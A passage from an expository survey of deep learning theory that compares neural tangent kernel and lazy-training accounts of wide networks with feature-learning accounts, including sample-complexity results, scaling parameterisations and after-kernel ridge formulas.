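$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i),$$

where τ is training time. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x then changes according to

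$$\frac{df(x)}{d\tau} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). An error at training point $x_i$ changes the prediction at x in proportion to $\Theta(x,x_i)$. This holds for a network of any width, but Θ generally changes as the parameters change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, Θ is non-random at initialisation and stays constant throughout training.

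For one hidden layer the limit takes two lines of algebra. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\rho(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$, and the derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $a_j\rho'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$. Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and averaging over many units gives

$$\Theta(x,x') = k(x,x') + x\cdot x'\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[\rho'(w\cdot x)\rho'(w\cdot x')\big].$$

The NNGP kernel comes from training the output weights, and the other term comes from training the input weights. For ReLU units and inputs of length one, the expectation is the probability that both inputs activate the same unit, (π − ψ)/2π, so

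$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\psi + 2(\pi-\psi)\cos\psi\big).$$

In a deep network, each further layer multiplies the previous NTK by the corresponding expectation of derivatives and adds that layer's NNGP kernel.

A constant NTK means that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

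This is a linear regression with p basis functions, one for each parameter. Each basis function is the derivative of the initial network's output with respect to that parameter, and its coefficient is the change in the parameter. The basis functions are usually not linear in x, but the random initial weights determine them before training, so they meet the convergence proof's requirement that the basis not depend on the labels.

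### Why the features barely move while the output changes

A network can learn while its hidden units stay almost the same, because many tiny changes add up in the output. Let m = 10,000, so 1/√m is 0.01. At initialisation, the output is the sum of 10,000 contributions of size about 0.01. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. Suppose training then moves each output weight by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the error. Each contribution changes by only about 0.0001, but the changes all move the output in the same direction, so they add up to about 1.

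The input weights also need to move only slightly. The input to each activation function changes by about 0.01, and so does each feature. As m grows, these changes shrink in proportion to 1/√m, while the change in the output stays the same size.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for a fully connected network whose hidden layers all have width m, the gap between the network's output and that of its linear approximation is at most of order 1/√m throughout training. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As m grew, the relative change in the weights fell as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m in the middle layers.

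The approximation can also work in less idealised cases. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using small batches and momentum. Its linear approximation, trained the same way, had very similar outputs, losses and accuracies throughout training.

### Anchored ridge and early stopping

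The coefficients of the linear approximation, $\theta-\theta_0$, start at zero. As with any linear model trained from zero, gradient descent therefore reaches the minimum-norm exact fit, because every step adds a combination of the gradients at the n training points and only one exact fit has that form. Training thus ends at the exact fit nearest to the initial parameters. If $F_0$ is the column of initial outputs at the training points, and K and $\mathbf{k}_x$ contain the NTK values, the final prediction is

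$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \mathbf{k}_x^\top K^{-1}(Y-F_0).$$

Averaged over random initialisations, $f_0$ and $F_0$ vanish, and the result is the minimum-norm kernel fit $\mathbf{k}_x^\top K^{-1}Y$.

The matching ridge penalty is $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, which grows with distance from the starting point $\theta_0$. With this anchored ridge, $K + \lambda I$ replaces $K$ in the formula, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero the solution approaches the one gradient descent converges to. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the parameters towards zero.

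Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to an anchored ridge. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue q, gradient descent run for time τ removes a fraction $1-e^{-q\tau}$ of the initial error, while an anchored ridge removes q/(q + λ). With λ = 1/τ, the fractions are 9.5% and 9.1% if qτ = 0.1, 63% and 50% if qτ = 1, and almost 100% and 91% if qτ = 10. Both methods learn the leading components and mostly leave out the weak ones, but early stopping separates them more sharply.

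The eigenvalues can differ greatly. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 for the NTK of a network of width 10,000. The error along the first component halves in about 15 units of time, and the error along the second in about 640. The first component is almost a constant function, so the network quickly learns the average label and takes much longer to tell the digits apart. Jacot and colleagues suggest early stopping on the grounds that the slow components are typically noisier.

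### The trained network is not a Bayesian posterior

An infinitely wide network therefore gives two different kernel predictions. Bayesian conditioning uses the NNGP kernel, and gradient descent on all layers uses the NTK. The mean after gradient descent is also a Gaussian process mean, but the covariance of that process is the NTK, which is not the covariance of the networks at initialisation.

If the only observation is a value of 1 at one input, each mean prediction is a ratio of kernel values. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer, the predictions at other inputs are as follows.

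| Angle from the training input | NNGP posterior mean | Mean after gradient descent (NTK) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 120° | 0.11 | −0.03 |

In this network, training the input weights as well makes the influence of a reading fall off faster with distance.

The spread around the mean differs too. At 60° the standard deviation is 0.561 for the NNGP posterior and 0.569 across networks trained from different initial weights. The NNGP formula takes the initial output at x and subtracts its best linear prediction based on the initial outputs at the training points. Gradient descent subtracts a different linear combination of those initial outputs, with weights given by the NTK, so its spread cannot be smaller. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all layers does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic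 model. There are exceptions when the two kernels are proportional, as in a network without biases whose activation function is the identity.

### Calculating the test error in advance

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that if a wide network's predictions approach those of a kernel fit at every input, its test error also approaches that of the kernel fit. The test-error formula for ridge regression should then predict how well the network generalises. This is the strongest evidence for the view, because the formula predicts the whole learning curve (the test error at each size of training set) and has no free parameters to fit to the measured errors.

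Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, tested an equivalent formula on real images. They computed the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on the data set, expanded the labels in those eigenfunctions and put the results into the formula. For the NTK of a two-layer network, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The NTK has nearly the same spectrum on both tasks, but the 0–1 task needs fewer examples because more of the variation in its labels lies on the leading eigenfunctions.

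The match was just as good for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Canatar and colleagues added noise to the labels, the formula also predicted the resulting peak in test error.

They then trained an actual network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear function of 25 inputs, at several noise levels. Its test error followed the theory up to a certain number of examples and then departed from it. In the eigenlearning paper, Simon and colleagues checked the fixed total of learnability on networks. The input space was ten points on a circle, and each of the kernel's ten eigenfunctions was the target in turn. For wide networks with various depths and activation functions, the learnabilities added up to approximately the number of training points.

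These calculations still require building a large kernel matrix and finding its eigenvectors. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step for kernels that treat all directions alike, which include the NNGP kernels and NTKs of fully connected networks. It starts from the principal components of the images, the uncorrelated directions in which the pixels vary, with variances $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$. If the images had a Gaussian distribution and the kernel were wide, the eigenfunctions would be approximately products of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution, in these components. Each eigenvalue would be a product of the matching variances, times a factor that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

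For example, suppose a Gaussian kernel has width $s$, with $\gamma_1/s^2 = 0.1$ and $\gamma_2/s^2 = 0.05$. Relative to the eigenvalue of the constant function, the eigenvalues of the first component, the second component and their product are then about 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005. A label that depends on the product therefore takes far more examples to learn than one that depends on either component alone.

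| Kernel and data | Preparation of the images | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, CIFAR-5m | None | About 9 |
| Laplace, SVHN (house numbers) | Partial whitening, equal lengths | About 21 |
| ReLU NTK, ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | Partial whitening, equal lengths | About 40 |

The approximation was accurate for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions in all three cases. CIFAR-5m contains more than five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. Whitening evens out the variances of the components, and the effective dimension is $R_0$ from the benign-overfitting condition, applied to those variances. Karkada and colleagues used the approximation to predict learning curves for tasks such as telling vehicles from animals, or even house numbers from odd ones. They also predicted how many ImageNet images a Laplace kernel needs to learn particular polynomials, including the constant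 factors.

The paper reports several limits of its method. The method fails when the kernel is too narrow or, for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, when the effective dimension is too low. It does worse on MNIST and on tabular data, which are further from Gaussian than photographs. It also uses about 80,000 labelled examples to measure the target's expansion, so it relies on a larger dataset to predict the error of models trained on smaller ones.

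Most of this evidence concerns kernel regression, so it confirms the theory of kernels more than the claim about networks. Karkada and colleagues did train three-layer networks whose features change, to fit polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images. The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but the training time grew with the inverse square root of the eigenvalue, whereas with a fixed kernel it would grow with the inverse. A component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long instead of 100. This suggests that the kernel predicts which functions are easy to learn but mispredicts how long they take to learn once the features change.

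### The conditions

This view requires the width to go to infinity while the data set stays fixed. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks with width but grows with the number of training examples, so a network wide enough for 256 images may be too narrow for 50,000.

A wide network's kernel stays nearly fixed during training only if the weights also have a suitable scale. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model stays close to its linear approximation, and show that this can happen to almost any model if its output is multiplied by a large factor α. For example, a model with a single parameter w might predict α(w² − 1), start at w = 1 and be trained to output 1. With α = 1, w must rise to 1.414, which changes the slope of the output with respect to w by 41%. With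 α = 100, w rises only to 1.005 and the slope changes by 0.5%.

For a network with one hidden layer of width m, training becomes lazy as m grows if the factor in front of the sum over hidden units shrinks more slowly than 1/m, as 1/√m does. With a factor of 1/m, the network has a different infinite-width limit, in which the features change during training.

The proof by Lee and colleagues also requires a learning rate below 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the NTK matrix, and the ridge formula requires squared loss. With cross-entropy loss, which is usual in classification, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target value. Late in training, this growth makes any earlier gap between the network and its linear approximation much larger.

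Researchers disagree about how often networks used in practice meet these conditions. Lee and colleagues suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may be in this regime. Chizat and colleagues thought it unlikely that lazy training explains the successes of networks on difficult tasks, because their convolutional networks did worse when made lazy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which Jacot co-wrote, gives kernel regression a more modest role than explaining why large networks generalise. It lists kernel regression among the solvable cases that give intuition about realistic systems, and compares such cases to the hydrogen atom in physics.

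### Finite width

In a network of finite width m, the NTK at initialisation is random and typically deviates from the limiting kernel by order 1/√m. It then drifts during training. Lee and colleagues proved only that this drift is at most of order 1/√m, but in their experiments it was closer to 1/m. At that rate, the initial randomness is the larger correction in a wide network, which explains why they predicted training more accurately with the NTK of the actual initial network than with the infinite-width formula.

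The randomness makes predictions vary from one initialisation to the next, and Canatar and colleagues partly attribute their network's departure from the theory at large sample sizes to this variance. Drift changes the kernel during training. In networks with three hidden layers of 500 units, Jacot and colleagues saw the NTK grow noticeably within 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. A larger kernel has the same effect as a higher learning rate and, as expected, their narrower networks converged faster than wide ones on handwritten digits.

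## The view that networks generalise because they learn their own basis

In a very wide network under the 1/√m scaling, the change in the features during training is a small correction to the kernel theory. Many researchers think that in the networks people actually use it is far too large for that, and that it is the main reason why these networks generalise. A network with one hidden layer of m units shows what is at stake. Its output is

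$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ define a basis function that training normally changes along with its coefficient $a_j$. If training adjusted only the $a_j$, this would be a fit on random features, and the convergence proof and the test-error formula would both apply.

### The assumptions behind a fixed kernel

Using a fixed kernel requires several assumptions that do little harm when fitting an astronomer's one-dimensional curve but a great deal of harm in a hundred dimensions.

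The features come before the labels, so the labels have no influence on how an exact fit divides its n units of learnability.

A fixed kernel such as the Gaussian computes similarity from the distance between raw inputs, so it predicts well when a new input has training inputs close to it. In many dimensions, hardly any are close. Favero notes that the typical distance between nearest neighbours among n points shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in d dimensions. If d = 100, going from a thousand examples to a million reduces that distance by about 7%, and halving it requires $2^{100}$ times as much data.

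A Gaussian kernel also measures similarity the same way in every direction. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 in each of 100 coordinates and the label depends only on the first. Their squared distance is 100, and the kernel counts all of it, although 99 is irrelevant to the label.

Training the input weights can remove this problem. Suppose that every $w_j$ ends up as a multiple $c_j u$ of a single direction u. The kernel of the trained features is then

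$$k(x,x') = \sum_j \rho(c_j\,u\cdot x + b_j)\,\rho(c_j\,u\cdot x' + b_j),$$

which depends on the inputs only through $u\cdot x$ and $u\cdot x'$. Two inputs with the same value of $u\cdot x$ now count as identical, however far apart they are, and the remaining problem is to fit a curve in one dimension.

This requires the weights to turn from random directions towards u, and so to move by about their own length. The kernel theory of networks assumes that they barely move.

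### Two limits of infinite width

Whether the weights move this far in a very wide network depends on the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. With 10,000 units and a factor of 1/√m = 0.01, tiny changes that all push the output the same way are enough to change it by 1. Now let the factor be 1/m = 0.0001. The initial contributions have random signs and add up to only about 0.01. To move the output by 1, training has to change each product $a_j\rho(w_j\cdot x)$ by about 1, which is as large as the product itself. The features therefore change by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. (The gradients also carry the factor 1/m, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to m to compensate.)

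Physicists call a description of this kind a mean-field theory. The output is an average over the units, so in the limit of infinite width the state of the network is the distribution of the weights $(a, w)$ across units. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the differential equation that this distribution obeys. The units behave like interacting particles, each moving at a velocity that depends on its own weights and those of all the other units. The equation is nonlinear, and its solution is not a minimum-norm fit with a kernel chosen in advance.

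Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to networks of any depth. They consider every way of scaling the initial weights, the layer multipliers and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some choices make training diverge, and others produce a network whose output stays at its initial value. They prove that each remaining choice leads either to a limit in which the features change or to training with a fixed kernel, but not both.

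| Scaling | Initial size of hidden weights | Initial size of output weights | Largest stable learning rate | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 1/√m | 1/√m | Constant | Fixed kernel |
| Standard (the default in the PyTorch library) | 1/√m | 1/√m | Proportional to 1/m | Fixed kernel |
| Maximal update | 1/√m | 1/m | Constant | Features change |

Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterisation, which lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field limit. Its initial weights differ from those of the other two scalings only in the output layer, where they are smaller, although the layers also learn at different speeds. In any limit where the features change, the initial output is exactly zero, so the untrained network is no longer a random draw from a useful Gaussian process either. *Tensor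 Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size of each parameter separately. The same division holds, with a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel regime.

The theorem that infinite width implies a fixed kernel therefore holds only for one family of scalings, which includes the default.

Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit exactly for Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word so that similar words get similar lists, and for learning to recognise handwritten characters from a handful of examples. In both tasks, the infinitely wide feature-learning network did better than the kernel limits and networks of finite width. In Word2Vec, feature learning separated the lists for American cities from those for states, while the lists in the kernel limit remained essentially random. Yang and Hu chose these tasks because they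 depend on learned features, so the kernel limits were expected to do poorly. It is more informative that the performance of finite networks approached that of the feature-learning limit as their width increased.

The theorem applies to training for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. Yang and Hu stress that finite-width networks do learn features under the standard scaling. The classification does not determine which limit better describes a particular network.

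### One network, lazy or not

Chizat and colleagues showed the difference within a single architecture. They trained a "student" network on labels generated by a smaller "teacher" network with three hidden units. In two dimensions, with 15 examples and 20 student units, the student's units turned to line up with the three teacher directions when the initial weights were small. The units hardly moved when the initial weights were large, which has the same effect as a large multiplier on the output. Both students fitted the training data almost exactly.

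In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 units, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at the error of the network's linear approximation. Stopping at the best moment in training did not remove the pattern, so a missing ridge penalty does not explain it. With the output scaled by 1/√m, where m is the number of units, the test error rose as units were added, but with 1/m it stayed close to zero. In their 2026 survey of deep learning theory, Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment with 200 units and changed only the output multiplier. At 0.1 the units clustered around the teacher's directions, and at 30 they barely moved even though the loss fell.

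This experiment favours feature learning by design, because the teacher has exactly the structure that units can learn by moving. Chizat and colleagues therefore also trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with output multipliers from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially as the multiplier grew, then levelled off. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training.

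However, the lazy network also reached only 61.0% on its own training images. Gradient descent learns some components of its linear approximation extremely slowly because their eigenvalues are very small. Part of the 28-point gap is therefore due to incomplete training, and we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the rest is due to a worse basis.

### Why a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^k examples

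Proofs avoid this difficulty because they can compare the best possible kernel fit with a trained network. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions and consider rotation-invariant kernels, which treat all directions alike, such as the NTK of a fully connected network.

The eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel on the sphere are polynomials called spherical harmonics, which fall into groups by degree. All those of degree k share one eigenvalue, because the kernel has no preferred direction. Their number is

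$$B(d,k) = \frac{2k+d-2}{k}\binom{k+d-3}{k-1},$$

or about $d^k/k!$ when d is large. For d = 100 there are 171,600 independent functions of degree three.

As with parity, each of these functions has learnability at most $n/B(d,k)$ because they share an eigenvalue. Reducing the mean squared error on a target of degree k to a quarter of the error from predicting zero therefore takes at least $B(d,k)/2$ examples, even if the target is as simple as a cubic function of one coordinate.

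Ghorbani and colleagues prove a sharper result for large d. If n lies well between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$, kernel ridge regression does as well as the best polynomial of degree k and learns essentially nothing of higher degree. No other way of fitting with a rotation-invariant kernel does better. A vanishing ridge penalty is enough to achieve this, because the many higher-degree components themselves act as a penalty. Exact fitting is harmless in this setting, even with noisy labels, but it does not help the kernel learn the target.

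The contrast is most extreme when a single hidden unit computes the target, $\rho(w_*\cdot x)$. If ρ is not a polynomial and the number of examples grows as a fixed power of d, the kernel's error stays above some positive level. For suitable smooth, increasing ρ, gradient descent on a single unit learns the same target from on the order of d log d examples, or about 460 when d = 100, up to a constant factor.

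Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out an odd consequence: one unit can learn a function that an infinitely wide network of such units cannot. This happens because of the scaling. With the factor 1/m, they expect very wide networks to learn these targets from a number of examples proportional to d. Their reasoning again uses symmetry. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, each unit's position matters only through three numbers: its output weight, its component along $w_*$, and the length of the rest of its weight vector. The particle equation then has three dimensions instead of d + 1. They support the final step, that the error goes to zero, with numerical solutions and a partial argument, not a full proof.

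### How one gradient step finds the directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove an advantage for a network trained by a simplified form of gradient descent. The inputs are Gaussian, with independent coordinates of variance one. The target is a polynomial of degree k that depends on only r directions in the d-dimensional input space, which are not specified in advance.

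The mechanism is visible in the gradient at the first step. Damian and colleagues pair up the hidden units so that the initial output is exactly zero. With ReLU units whose initial weight vectors have length one, the average downhill direction for unit j is

$$2a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,x\,\mathbf{1}(w_j\cdot x\ge 0)\big] \approx \frac{2a_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw_j, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big],$$

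after subtraction of the constant and linear parts of the labels. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target, averaged over the inputs. The target does not change along irrelevant directions, so H sends every vector into the space of relevant ones. If the target depends on one direction u, then $Hw_j$ is a multiple of u for every unit, whatever its initial weights.

With d = 100, a random $w_j$ of length one has a component of about 0.1 along u, so the useful part of the gradient has length of order 0.1. The average over n examples also contains random error with length of order √(d/n). The two lengths are equal when n = d² = 10,000, which is why the theorem requires about d² examples.

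Damian and colleagues set the weight decay in this first step so that it cancels the initial weights exactly, and the weights that remain point into the relevant space. They then draw new random biases and train only the output weights, with weight decay. This second step is an ordinary ridge fit on random features in r dimensions instead of d. The method needs on the order of $d^2r + dr^k$ examples. The table compares this with the fixed kernel for d = 100 and r = 2.

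| Degree k | Independent functions B(100, k) | Minimum for a fixed kernel | Order of examples for the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,049 | 2,525 | 20,400 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 85,800 | 20,800 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 2.2 million | 21,600 |
| 5 | 91,790,820 | 46 million | 23,200 |

The kernel column gives the minimum number of samples needed to reduce the error on the degree-k part to a quarter. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the required number grows. The theorem gives no guarantee for quadratic targets, and at degree three the constants could easily cancel a ratio of four. From degree four on, they seem very unlikely to cancel the ratio.

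Damian and colleagues tested their method with d = 10 on a degree-four polynomial in one coordinate, with half its variance in the quadratic part. The method reached almost zero excess error with only 100 hidden units. Random features and the linearised network, with penalties tuned on separate data, learned only the quadratic part, so their error stayed at half the variance. The learned features also transferred to new tasks. After training on about d² examples of this polynomial, the network needed only a few examples to make progress on a cubic function of the same coordinate. Without that training, it needed about d³.

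The proof does not cover ordinary training, in which both layers change together over many steps. Other theorems rely on different simplifications. Damian and colleagues describe concurrent work by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz on inputs whose coordinates are 1 or −1, in the mean-field limit. It identifies the targets that a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. Roughly, these are sums of products, each adding at most one new coordinate, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. Training finds $x_1$ first, and each coordinate found makes the next easier to detect. Simon and colleagues list several more results in which networks learn from fewer examples than kernel methods do, including one by Ba and colleagues.

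### Learning rates once the features are trained

The theorem of Damian and colleagues does not establish an advantage for quadratic targets, but one exists. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer whose activation function squares its input. The network's output is a quadratic function of x, described by a d by d matrix S that training builds up from the input weights. The target has a matrix of the same kind, whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$. When γ is large, a few directions account for nearly all of the target.

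They find that with noisy labels and the best weight decay the excess error falls as

$$\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{-1+\frac{1}{2\gamma}},$$

beginning when n is somewhat larger than d. This is the best rate that any method can achieve in their setting. For a rotation-invariant kernel, all 5,049 quadratic functions in 100 dimensions cost the same. With 1,000 examples their learnability is at most 0.2, so at least 64% of the error of predicting zero remains, whatever γ is. For the trained network with γ = 1, the rate gives a factor of about 0.32 at the same n, again up to a constant.

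Networks can still overfit when their features are trained. If the weight decay is too weak, the excess error rises as n approaches the order of d² and peaks there, as it does for a ridge fit with p near n. Tuning the weight decay removes the peak. A few large eigenvalues of the learned matrix stand apart and correspond to directions that the network has learned, while the fitted noise forms a bulk of smaller eigenvalues around zero.

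The calculation uses formulas that have been proved only when n is proportional to d² and the penalty is constant. Defilippis and colleagues assumed the formulas also hold outside that range, and found excellent agreement between the result and trained networks with d between 100 and 800. They study the minimum of the training objective, not the path gradient descent takes to it.

### Targets that give no advantage

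Feature learning helps when the target depends mainly on a few directions or has some other structure that a network can learn from the labels. A general polynomial of degree k in d variables has about $d^k/k!$ free coefficients, and no method can determine them from far fewer examples.

In intermediate cases, the network's advantage shrinks gradually as γ falls. In the formula of Defilippis and colleagues, halving the excess error takes about 2.5 times as much data if γ = 2, 4 times as much if γ = 1 and 64 times as much if γ = 0.6. As γ approaches 0.5, the target spreads over so many directions that the advantage disappears.

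The relevant directions can also be hard to find, even when there are few of them. If the average second derivative H is zero, the first gradient step contains almost no information about them. This happens for Hermite polynomials of degree three or more in a single direction, because they are uncorrelated with every quadratic function for Gaussian inputs. Damian and colleagues argue that gradient descent then needs at least about $d^{k/2}$ examples for degree k, or a million for degree six in 100 dimensions. Their argument treats the random error in the gradients as if an adversary had chosen it, a step they call heuristic. Later work, such as *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), is more optimistic. For a single unknown direction, that limit is of the order of d examples.

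### Gaussian inputs and real data

Nearly all of these proofs assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction. This case is hard for a fixed kernel, because its learnability is divided among all d directions, and for a network, because it has to find the relevant directions from the labels alone.

Photographs, by contrast, have a low effective dimension, which Karkada and colleagues measured as about 9 for images like those in CIFAR-10 and about 40 for small ImageNet images that they had partly whitened. A sphere in 9 dimensions has only 156 independent functions of degree three and 450 of degree four. In 40 dimensions the counts are 11,440 and 122,590, still far fewer than the million or so images in ImageNet. Effective dimension is a crude summary and the conversion is rough, but these counts suggest that the separations in the table greatly overstate the kernel's disadvantage on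 such data. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves expected fixed random features to depend on the smaller dimension when the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

This helps a fixed kernel only if the label depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most. A small detail can decide what an object is while contributing little to pixel variance. Low dimension is also not a complete explanation, since Favero cites estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image data in the tens or hundreds, where the curse of dimensionality is still severe. As noted earlier, the fixed kernels of convolutional networks can still escape the curse if the target is local.

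We also learn little about depth from the proofs. Favero notes that theory for the feature-learning limit has mostly dealt with two-layer networks, and describes images as hierarchies in which edges form textures and textures form objects. A polynomial in a few directions has no such hierarchy. If deep networks generalise by building features layer by layer, these theorems cover only the simplest part of the process.

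In their April 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues conclude that linearised networks often give "overly pessimistic predictions for sample complexity" because they miss feature learning. They add that the solvable models with trained features each cover one part of the subject, and that no common framework has emerged. "Often" is about right, since the gap in sample complexity between linearised and feature-learning networks is certain for some targets and absent for others. Experiments have to determine how much of it carries over to real tasks.

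### The reply that kernels can learn too

The proofs compare trained networks with kernels that somebody chose before seeing the labels. Wilson's reply, that people can also learn kernels from data, applies to them directly. In the setting of Damian and colleagues one can do without the network. For Gaussian inputs, the average of $y(xx^\top - I)$ equals H, so the matrix

$$\hat H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i x_i^\top - I)$$

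is an estimate of H from the data. One can take its r leading eigenvectors, project the inputs onto them, and run ordinary kernel ridge regression in r dimensions. This does the same two jobs as the network, which finds the directions in its first step and then makes a ridge fit. Damian and colleagues acknowledge an earlier algorithm by Chen and Meka that also starts from a spectral estimate of this general kind, is not a form of gradient descent, and needs a number of examples only proportional to d.

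The advantage therefore comes from adapting the kernel to the labels, and neural networks are one way to do this. A practical benefit of networks is that the user doesn't need to know in advance that the target depends on r directions or that second derivatives will reveal them. But once the labels help determine K, neither the Gaussian process interpretation nor the test-error formula carries over without further argument.

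## The view that a trained network is a ridge fit with a learned kernel

Adapting the kernel to the labels does not have to mean giving up the ridge formula. On the fourth view, a trained network still predicts with

$$f(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y,$$

but the kernel values must come from the network as it is after training, not from the random network at the start. Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, gave the NTK at the end of training the name that researchers still use, the after kernel. Long tested it on pairs of handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs. For a good part of training, a standard kernel classifier built on the after kernel made fewer test errors than the network that had supplied it.

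### Why weight decay leads to the ridge formula

Suppose that training minimises half the sum of squared errors plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and that it has converged. The gradient is then zero, which means

$$\lambda\theta = \sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

Multiply both sides by the gradient of the output at a new input x. On the right, the products of gradients are values of the after kernel Θ. On the left stands $\lambda\,\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$. If the network has κ layers of weights, ReLU units and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^\kappa$. For such functions Euler's theorem gives $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x) = \kappa f(x)$, so

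$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{\lambda\kappa}\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

The weighted ridge fit had the same form, a sum of n kernel functions, each multiplied by a residual divided by the penalty. The same algebra therefore gives the ridge formula with penalty λκ. The argument does not require the features to stay fixed or the network to be wide.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive this result for infinitely wide networks whose features change. They show that the result needs weight decay because, without it, the influence of the initial weights never dies out and the final prediction depends on the kernel's whole history during training. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The kernel formula reproduced the network's test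 predictions with weight decay (λ > 0) but not without it (λ = 0).

### Solving for the kernel

The formula is of little use for prediction without the kernel, which depends on the final weights. Lauditi and colleagues calculate the kernel without training a network. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is an average over hidden units, so they only need to describe a typical unit at the end of training.

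With one hidden layer, a unit has an output weight a and, for each training example i, an input $h_i$ to its activation function ρ. Write $r_j$ for the residuals. At convergence, every unit satisfies

$$h_i = \frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\sum_j r_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j)\,\rho'(h_j)\,a, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\sum_j r_j\,\rho(h_j).$$

The parameter γ sets the strength of feature learning. The network's output is multiplied by 1/γ, so training becomes lazy as γ goes to zero. The equations are self-consistent because the residuals depend on the kernel, the kernel on the units, and the units on the residuals. The solver starts from a guess for the kernel, simulates the training of a sample of units with that kernel, recalculates the kernel from those units, and repeats until the kernel stops changing.

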